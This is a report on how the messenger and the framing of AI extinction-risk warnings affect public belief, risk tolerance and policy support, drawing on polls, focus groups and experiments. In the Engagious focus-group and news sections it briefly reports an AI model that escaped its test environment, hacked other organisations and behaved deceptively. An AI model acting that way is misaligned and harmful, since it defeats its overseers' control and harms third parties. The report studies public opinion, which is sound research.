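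Stating uncertainty early may also protect trust in a source whose estimate later changes, as many AI estimates have. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had told them. Their trust in the representative fell, but less so if the representative had admitted uncertainty at first.

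### Trust in whoever manages the risk

People can trust a forecaster's estimate of a risk without trusting those in charge of the technology. With AI, the forecaster sometimes works for a company that creates the risk. Attributing an estimate to such an insider therefore gives respondents a reason to revise their belief about the risk, but it also reminds them who controls the technology.

In research on other hazards, trust and acceptance are correlated. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, surveyed 1,001 Swiss citizens about gene technology and tested a model in which trust affects acceptance indirectly. In this model, people who trust the institutions using the technology see less risk and more benefit in it, and those perceptions determine whether they accept it.

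Siegrist's model includes both belief and tolerance. Lower perceived risk is mostly a change in belief, though people who call a technology "risky" may be thinking of how bad an accident would be as well as how likely it is. Higher perceived benefit raises tolerance, because people will accept a larger risk for a larger reward. The example of the respondent who halved her estimate of the benefits illustrates this link between benefit and tolerance.

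A large retest also found a link between trust and perceived risk. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands to rate 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. AI was not among them. When a person's trust in the authorities regulating a hazard was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower and perceived benefit 0.16 higher. Both associations are small, but trust was linked to perceived benefit about as strongly as to perceived risk, so the results don't suggest that trust matters only through belief about the danger.

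An earlier study of 90 students found that trust mattered only when people felt they knew little about a hazard. Pauer and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. In an exploratory analysis, trust mattered somewhat more when people felt they lacked personal control. If that holds for AI, trust could matter a good deal for extinction, which individuals have almost no control over, and less for a chatbot they can stop using.

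People may trust a technology's makers because they already like the technology, so none of this shows that trust causes acceptance. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found that people's attitudes to GM food shaped how they judged the motives of whoever was informing them about it, and that trust was not driving perceived risk. Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005) used three sets of British data to ask whether trust in regulators was a cause or a consequence of accepting GM food. Siegrist's review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), concluded that the importance of trust varies between hazards and between groups, and that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. It called for more experiments. Randomly assigning the name on an estimate avoids part of this problem.

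The case that anger or a sense of imposition can change how much risk people tolerate rests on broader research. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over hazards come from distrust of the people who analyse and manage them, not from public ignorance. Times Higher Education's *Trust me, I'm a politician* summarises findings that people judge a risk less acceptable when it is hard to control, when others impose it without consent, or when some people get the benefits while others bear the danger. Because these findings concern acceptability, they are more relevant to tolerance than the consensus experiments. But they describe features of the risk, so an estimate's source could change someone's threshold only by bringing those features to mind. A forecasting group with no stake in AI is much less able to do that than an AI company.

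### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

A company that warns about its own technology risks losing customers and inviting regulation, so listeners may conclude that its staff believe the warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is serious. She estimates that company scientists would issue a public warning 60% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. A warning is therefore six times as likely if the danger is serious, so hearing one multiplies her odds by six and raises her estimate from 2% to about 11%. Another listener also starts at 2% and accepts the 60% figure, but he suspects that warnings are partly advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. He thinks the scientists would issue one 40% of the time even if the danger weren't serious. His ratio is only 1.5, so his estimate rises from 2% to about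 3%.

His suspicion is common. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that AI as capable as humans might well arrive by 2030. In an October 2026 article, he recalls that many readers accused him of buying into "AI CEO hype". Todd's forecast was about capability, but a warning of extinction also implies extraordinarily capable AI, so it is open to the same complaint.

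Some old evidence suggests that suspected motives matter. Hovland and Weiss cite a wartime study in which an army film changed fewer opinions among viewers who thought it was propaganda. They point out that those viewers may have been harder to persuade of anything. Their own experiment removed that problem by assigning the sources, but it varied the sources' general trustworthiness, not whether they were speaking against their own interest.

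Even a listener who takes the warning as sincere may change both her estimate of the risk and the level of risk she will accept. She may raise her estimate because an insider would know, then accept less risk because she wonders why the insider's company is still building the technology. An experiment on AI warnings that records only whether she accepts the risk would count both changes as one source effect.

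### When it makes sense to defer

Relying on a source is often reasonable, because few people can work out the risk from AI for themselves, and giving more weight to whoever has been right before is a good way to become more accurate. Credentials are a poor substitute for a track record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that the most respected cold war analysts disagreed fundamentally. They couldn't all have deserved a weight close to 1. The same is true of Yampolskiy, who puts the risk from AI at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

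Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September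 2026.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same group underestimated AI performance on a test of cybersecurity skills by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their own detailed scenario of rapid AI progress had overestimated the pace. They estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later revised that estimate to about 75%.

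A sensible listener might give company leaders more weight than superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, because the leaders can see their companies' unreleased systems and they decide what to build next. Those advantages help them predict what AI will be able to do next year, but help much less in predicting whether it will kill everyone. Giving the leaders more weight on speed is awkward for a survey writer who introduces superforecasters as the people with the best record, and for a public that has little trust in the companies.

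Success on short-range questions is also weak evidence of accuracy about extinction because extinction forecasts can hardly ever be tested. If the concerned experts in the 2023 forecasting project (20% by 2100) and the sceptics (0.12%) each spread their risk evenly over the years, the concerned experts would give any one year a 99.7% chance of passing safely, and the sceptics 99.998%. A safe year is therefore only 1.003 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the concerned experts'. A catastrophe would settle the disagreement, but there might be no one left to assess the forecasts.

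Forecasting skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how that success decays on less ordinary ones. The same doubt applies to human forecasters. The record on AI progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate slightly, since they raised it themselves when they supposed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, but it is not a reason to adopt the company insiders' 10%.

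A good forecasting record also has no bearing on the threshold for acceptable risk. A forecaster who has been right a hundred times may know better than a nurse how probable a catastrophe is, but has no special authority on how much risk the nurse should accept for her children.

### Asking people to assume the number

If respondents must assume that the stated probability is true, the source should not affect their answers by changing their belief about the probability. A person told to suppose a 10% risk works with 10% whether the estimate is attributed to a scientist or a company. Any source effect that remains should come from how much risk respondents will tolerate.

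The instruction works only if people follow it, and some won't. A respondent with a threshold of 8% and a prior of 2% will refuse the risk if she fully believes the 10% estimate. If she gives the estimate a weight of only 0.8, she will put the risk at 7.3% and accept it. If she fully believed a scientist's estimate but gave a company's a weight of 0.8, she would seem to tolerate more risk when a company made the estimate, even though her threshold was 8% in both cases. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents afterwards what probability they had in mind when they answered.

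## What happens when AI warnings are attributed to named people, experts or companies

No published experiment appears to have varied both the source of an AI risk estimate and the number in it, then asked people how much risk they would accept. The publicised SARA results don't compare sources. The closest experiments varied the source of a message that contained no probability, and measured beliefs about AI or support for a policy.

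### Scientists and journalists

The most careful of these tests concerned AI's energy use rather than the risk of extinction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups, or about 430 people per group if the groups were equal in size. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, and a control group read nothing. The text was either positive (AI helps buildings save energy) or negative (AI uses as much energy as whole countries), and it was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet.

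Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when the source was a scientist and by 20.7 when it was a news outlet. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points with the scientist and 30.4 with the news outlet. Switching the source therefore changed the rating by at most two points, compared with about 50 for switching from the positive text to the negative one.

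Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger made a detectable difference to only one outcome. The positive text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by nine points more when it came from a scientist. They measured more than a dozen outcomes for two kinds of message, so chance alone would probably have produced at least one such difference.

The result for policy support is less clear. The negative text increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and by 5.4 points on average across both sources, which implies about 3.3 points for the news outlet. The gap between the two sources is about four points, with a margin of error of about six, based on a rough calculation from the published p-values. That margin is small compared with the 50-point shift in beliefs, but it is larger than the text's average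 effect on support for regulation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the message affected beliefs far more than the messenger did, but it can't rule out a messenger effect on policy support.

The two sources were also fairly similar, since the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings and both versions therefore had scientific authority behind them. Americans tend to trust both kinds of source. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, university AI researchers and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody. Comparing a university scientist with an AI company would be more informative, because distrust of the company might change how much risk people tolerate as well as how much they believe the warning.

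Experiments on scientific consensus have also covered AI, though not warnings about it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for AI. This shows that scientific authority can make people more favourable towards AI, but the message gave readers new information (that scientists agree) rather than only attributing the same information to a different source.

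### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of the largest AI systems. Pollsters soon asked the public about the proposed pause. Their results are too old to show what the public thinks now, but they include the only randomised comparison we found between people who were told who was behind an AI warning and people who weren't.

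On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults about the letter and the "profound risks to society and humanity" it cited, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said they would. Because the question gave only one side of the argument, YouGov ran a second poll that randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings. Later that month, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked a more neutral version for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

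| Wording | Fieldwork and sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 1,000 technology leaders" signed a letter citing risks | 3 April, 20,810 adults | 69% | 13% |
| No letter mentioned | 7–11 April, about a third of 1,000 adult citizens | 57% | 22% |
| Same wording as on 3 April | 7–11 April, about a third of the same sample | 61% | 19% |
| Same again, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 7–11 April, about a third of the same sample | 60% | 20% |
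| "Some" technology leaders signed, while others disagreed | Mid-April, 2,444 adults | 51% | 25% |

Elsey and Moss give the lowest figure in YouGov's randomised test as 58%, not 57%. On either figure, support was three or four points higher when the letter was mentioned. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is at least seven points, so the true effect could have been zero or around ten. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per group to detect a four-point difference reliably. Its conclusion that wording "seems to have little effect" describes the results fairly, but the test was too small to show that the effect was negligible.

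None of these wordings named a signatory. The versions that mentioned the letter attributed it to a large group of "technology leaders", which could suggest either expertise or a commercial interest. They also gave the letter's reason for wanting a pause, so even a clear difference in responses could have come from the stated danger rather than the people who signed. A better test would have put the same sentence about profound risks in every version and mentioned the technology leaders in only some.

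The largest difference in YouGov's results was between two polls that used the same original wording. Support was eight points lower in the second poll, a gap too large to be chance. YouGov ran the first poll soon after the letter's release and asked about the pause just after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, it dropped that earlier question and asked about nine possible causes of human extinction before asking about the pause. It also sampled adult citizens rather than all adults. Any of these changes could have lowered support, and their combined effect was about twice as large as the effect of mentioning the letter.

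Elsey and Moss wrote "some" instead of "more than 1,000" to put less pressure on respondents to agree, and they suggest this more neutral wording may explain why they found lower support. Their survey also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, and another 4% said they didn't know. But about 20% of YouGov's respondents were already unsure, and opposition was five points higher in Elsey and Moss's survey, so the neutral option probably doesn't explain the whole nine-point gap in support with YouGov's balanced version.

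The sources of the objections may have contributed. YouGov attributed them to unnamed "critics", whereas Elsey and Moss attributed them to "other technology leaders", who seemed to have the same standing as the signatories. Opponents may be more persuasive when they seem to know as much as supporters. However, the two organisations also drew their samples from different online panels and adjusted them differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who objected.

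*Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that 25% of survey respondents in six countries said they trusted the letter more because Elon Musk had signed it. Respondents may have misjudged his influence, though. Someone who already favoured a pause might credit Musk for an opinion she would have held without him, and someone he did influence might not notice. Only a comparison with people who saw the letter without his name could show the effect of his name.

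### Technology bosses as messengers

By 2026, groups trying to persuade the public were testing warnings from the heads of AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on 28 and 29 July in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. They heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

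In the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". People who had considered catastrophic AI far-fetched now had an example of a system getting out of control.

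This may mean that an incident persuades people who distrust the usual messengers, since they don't have to take a company boss's word for the danger. But the August script also included an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The sessions also had different participants, and Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. The conservatives might have responded just as well to the new script if it had kept the three names.

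Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, the July groups also supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". If people already support the policies, a more trusted messenger could make catastrophe seem much more plausible to them without changing their policy preferences. An experiment that measured only policy support would then show no effect from the change of messenger.

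In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is a fundamental existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risks. Many found the warnings persuasive, but a majority didn't trust him. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about.

These respondents were judging Musk both as someone warning of the danger and as someone in charge of it, so his name could affect their belief in the risk and their tolerance of it separately. Slingshot Strategies did not ask how likely they thought the danger was or how much risk they would accept, so the poll shows that people can judge him separately in the two roles, but not how his name affects their belief or tolerance.

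### Why people rejected the 2023 extinction statement

If people judge a warning partly by who makes it, some of those who disagree with a famous warning may be objecting to its signatories. A useful test case is the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, because researchers asked people who disagreed with it to explain why.

In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 US adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 59% agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. They also asked the same people whether they supported it, and 58% said they did and 22% said they opposed it. The researchers varied the order of the questions and answer options, but they report no version that changed who had signed the statement.

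For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers in their own words, then classified the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Of those 342, 36% mentioned other priorities, often climate change, 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller shares said people would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), or thought it incapable of such harm (5.0%). A comment could fall into more than one category.

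Many dissenters objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another thought catastrophe must be a long way off because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Younger dissenters mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%).

Some comments (2.9%) dismissed the fear as science fiction, but none of the reported categories was distrust of the signatories. The absence of that category is weak evidence that the messengers didn't put people off. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones afterwards. For example, someone who dislikes technology billionaires may write that climate change is more urgent.

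In an online discussion of the results, a reader suggested a subtler explanation. People may judge a risk by whether others like them are worried about it, and the best-known people warning about AI are mostly white men with technical backgrounds. A woman or a non-technical person might therefore dismiss the warning as someone else's concern. The reader concluded that a more varied group should deliver the warnings.

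The researchers replied that an experiment comparing different messengers would be interesting and relatively easy to run, but that their existing data didn't fit the hypothesis that women discount warnings from men. If it were true, women should be less concerned about AI than men. Instead, women supported a pause and regulation more than men did, and were more inclined to expect harm. In the April 2023 survey, Elsey and Moss found that opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as high among men as among women.

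The reply counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which a mismatch between messenger and audience outweighs everything else, but it doesn't show that the messenger has no effect. Women may be more concerned for other reasons, and might be even more concerned if they heard the same warning from a woman. The surveys compared men's and women's average attitudes, so they didn't test the hypothesis's claim about how each group's attitudes would change with a different messenger. The reply also doesn't cover race or technical background.

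Agreement with the statement might be a poor outcome measure for such an experiment anyway. After the talk, the Harvard audience polled by Kestin and Soares raised its median estimate of the risk by 20 percentage points, but the share who wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, since it had little room to increase. A broader sample would leave more room, but agreement still wouldn't measure how likely people think extinction is.

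### What Anthropic's employees said in September 2026

Claims about the effect of real warnings differ. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying in March that AI company chiefs were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI. Both could be right, since warnings can frighten people without making them more interested in regulation. But Sacks was giving his impression and the paper relied on trends over time, so neither had a comparison group.

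Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 seemed to offer a natural test of what happens when a warning comes from a named person. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not give a probability. Welch (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that he also accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

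The number came from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. He gave his estimate, more than 10% within a decade, in a reply to Coxon. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent AI, one more capable than humans, pursue the goals people intend. VandeHei and Allen also quote his colleague Samuel Marks, who works on methods for supervising advanced AI. Marks said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried.

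The "10% from Anthropic's staff" was Hubinger's estimate alone, and he gave it as a lower limit. Coxon and Marks agreed that AI might kill everyone, but they gave different timeframes, and Marks included outcomes other than extinction. News coverage made it easy to combine the three statements. VandeHei and Allen wrote in their opening summary of the warnings that AI could destroy humans "this decade", while Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years. If his 10% risk were the same every year, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

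News organisations also attributed the estimate differently. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) called Hubinger a top researcher. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, called him a safety executive. McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), for Fox Business, put the number in the headline and linked it to the colleague who had resigned. Depending on the article, a reader could take Hubinger for a scientist reporting what he knows, a manager responsible for the danger, or a supporter of a whistleblower.

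The AFP report said that Hubinger considered the risk from current models "low", but the headlines left this out. His 10% estimate depended on future systems, so someone who read only a headline might think it applied to products already on sale.

The warnings also came a few days after Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase. People had read over the summer about AI tools that hacked organisations during tests, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to VandeHei and Allen, critics accused the companies of exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless not to take the insiders seriously, because insiders could see models the public couldn't.

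### Polls before and after the warnings

The most useful poll from before September is The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which measured how likely voters thought that outcome was a little over three months before Coxon resigned. The Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune began five days after his resignation. CBS News published its poll the same week, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026.

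| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Perceived likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |
| Politico and Public First (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Perceived risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
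| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026, Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, repeated question | Published 30 March and 30 September 2026, US adults | Whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% say more harm in September, little changed |
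| YouGov | 2023 and 2026, US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42% to 61%, conservatives 45% to 44% |

In June, 27% told The Argument that they thought extinction likely, and in September, 63% told Politico that they saw at least a moderate risk. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that fear more than doubled over the summer, because the two questions measured different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could, without changing her mind, tell The Argument that it is unlikely and tell Politico that the risk is moderate or even significant.

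Whether perceived likelihood rose or fell, and by how much, depends on which of Politico's answers count as "likely". It fell by 10 percentage points if only "almost certain" counts, but rose by 10 points if "significant" also counts, and by 36 if "moderate" does too. The samples also differed, as The Argument surveyed registered voters, while Politico included adults who can't or don't vote.

Even if pollsters had asked identical questions before and after the warnings, any change in the answers would have reflected everything that happened in between. No group of Americans heard only Hubinger's number or only his name, and many probably heard both along with the story of Coxon's resignation. Others heard President Trump dismiss the danger. A change in the polls could be due to the insiders' authority, the 10% figure, the drama of Coxon's resignation, the amount of coverage or the earlier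 hacking incidents. If the polls didn't change, several of these influences could have cancelled each other out.

Quinnipiac's repeated question is still the best comparison, because the wording stayed the same and the polls were only six months apart. The results suggest that the warnings did not make Americans much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives. However, the question doesn't directly measure concern about the catastrophic risk Hubinger was warning about. Someone who expects AI to be useful at work until it causes a catastrophe could give Quinnipiac the same answer both times, even if their estimate of extinction risk had risen sharply.

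People may also have heard such warnings too often for one more to matter. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge of the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. If the public is similar, an insider's warning would most affect people who had paid no attention to AI before September, and a national average could hide much of that change.

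In YouGov's polling, concern rose by 19 percentage points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. This matches what Engagious found in July, when warnings from AI company bosses convinced liberals but not conservatives. However, YouGov's comparison covers more than three years, so the rise among liberals could have come well before the September warnings. Conservatives might also have been listening to Trump, who had played down the danger. Even so, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

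The September polls show more about how people regard the sources of the warnings. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. Quinnipiac found that only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. If both polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans think AI leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them. Attributing a 10% estimate to a company leader could make these people more likely to believe the number but less willing to accept the risk.

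## Describing AI risk as extinction, everyday harm or lost benefit

The same Anthropic employee could describe AI risk as extinction, lost jobs, or medical advances that people will miss if AI goes wrong. Experiments on these descriptions are larger than most experiments on messengers, but in none of them did researchers ask people for the highest risk they would accept. Researchers have instead measured how likely or serious people think a harm is, whether they would act on it, and whether they support developing AI.

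### Whether extinction warnings crowd out everyday harms

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes this, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Other critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Apart from a control group that read nothing, each participant read five headlines with short introductions on a single theme, which was either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had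 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. When the third experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

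"Capability" is an awkward measure because the question asked how likely AI was to cause the harm or be capable of causing it. Someone could think AI capable of wiping out humanity but very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate ratings of how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

If extinction warnings crowd out other worries, people who read about catastrophe should rate present harms lower than the control group does. Their ratings were lower in only one of the seven comparisons.

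| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
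| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only fall was in the perceived impact of present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment's margin of error was about 0.3 points for both likelihood and impact, based on a rough calculation from the uncorrected p-values. The results therefore make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely, which is good evidence against a large distraction effect.

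A blog post about the result, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, describes it as part of a wider pattern in which people who worry about one AI danger also tend to worry about others. The table gives that reading less support, because one of the rises was clear in the first experiment but smaller in the third, where it could have been due to chance.

Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate should not treat the two as "either-or". Survey respondents can rate every harm highly, but newspaper space, research money and legislators' time are limited, and extinction warnings could take a larger share of them without changing anyone's ratings.

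People do answer differently when they have to choose between issues. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind the everyday problems of healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Both questions measured policy priorities, whereas the Zurich ratings concerned AI's capability and the likelihood and impact of harms. Neither team asked how much AI risk people would accept.

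### Which harms make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an October 2025 test by the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations to find out which AI harms would move the public to act. The organisations' stated aim is to build public demand for AI regulation. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans. Respondents picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

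Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

These scores are relative, so the extinction messages could have come last and still had an effect. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without that line, people chose the theme's other messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

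The Seismic team suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own lives, but acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Avoiding reminders of death can't fully explain the results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did better. The Zurich ratings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people have less reason to sign a petition about catastrophe because they think it is less likely than job losses.

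Another possibility is that job losses seem closer in time. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The experiment measured worry, not acceptance, and people given the 2026 date were not significantly more worried than those given 2060. They may not have believed the date, but the result counts against the idea that campaigners can raise alarm simply by giving an earlier one.

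According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms, and extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. Seismic got the same result in a different country, which makes the finding more credible.

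Neither test measured how much risk people would accept, so a message's poor score for mobilisation does not show that people tolerate the risk it describes. Suppose a man would refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but doubts that a petition would reduce it. In either test, he might choose a message about jobs because he thinks his signature could help there.

Mentioning extinction may also be more persuasive at the end of a message than at the beginning. In the summer 2026 focus groups, Engagious found that the most compelling story began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then raised future catastrophe. But Engagious did not randomize the order, so the escape story might have been just as persuasive at the start.

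### Longer articles and human-like language

A single sentence about AI has little effect on support for it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an American experiment in which 59% of people favoured developing AI after reading a "social progress" sentence, compared with 55% after a "Pandora's box" sentence that mentioned the possible end of humanity and 58% after neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

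Full articles can have a larger effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment published in 2025. Researchers gave some 3,000 Americans a brief definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The other described its risks in the same areas, such as pupils who never learn to write well. The risks were mostly everyday ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of describing extinction.

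People's belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale after they read the article about risks, and rose by 0.24 after they read the one about benefits. Support for developing AI further moved by the same amounts, so the risk article had nearly three times the effect of the benefit article on both measures. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article had no clear effect on it.

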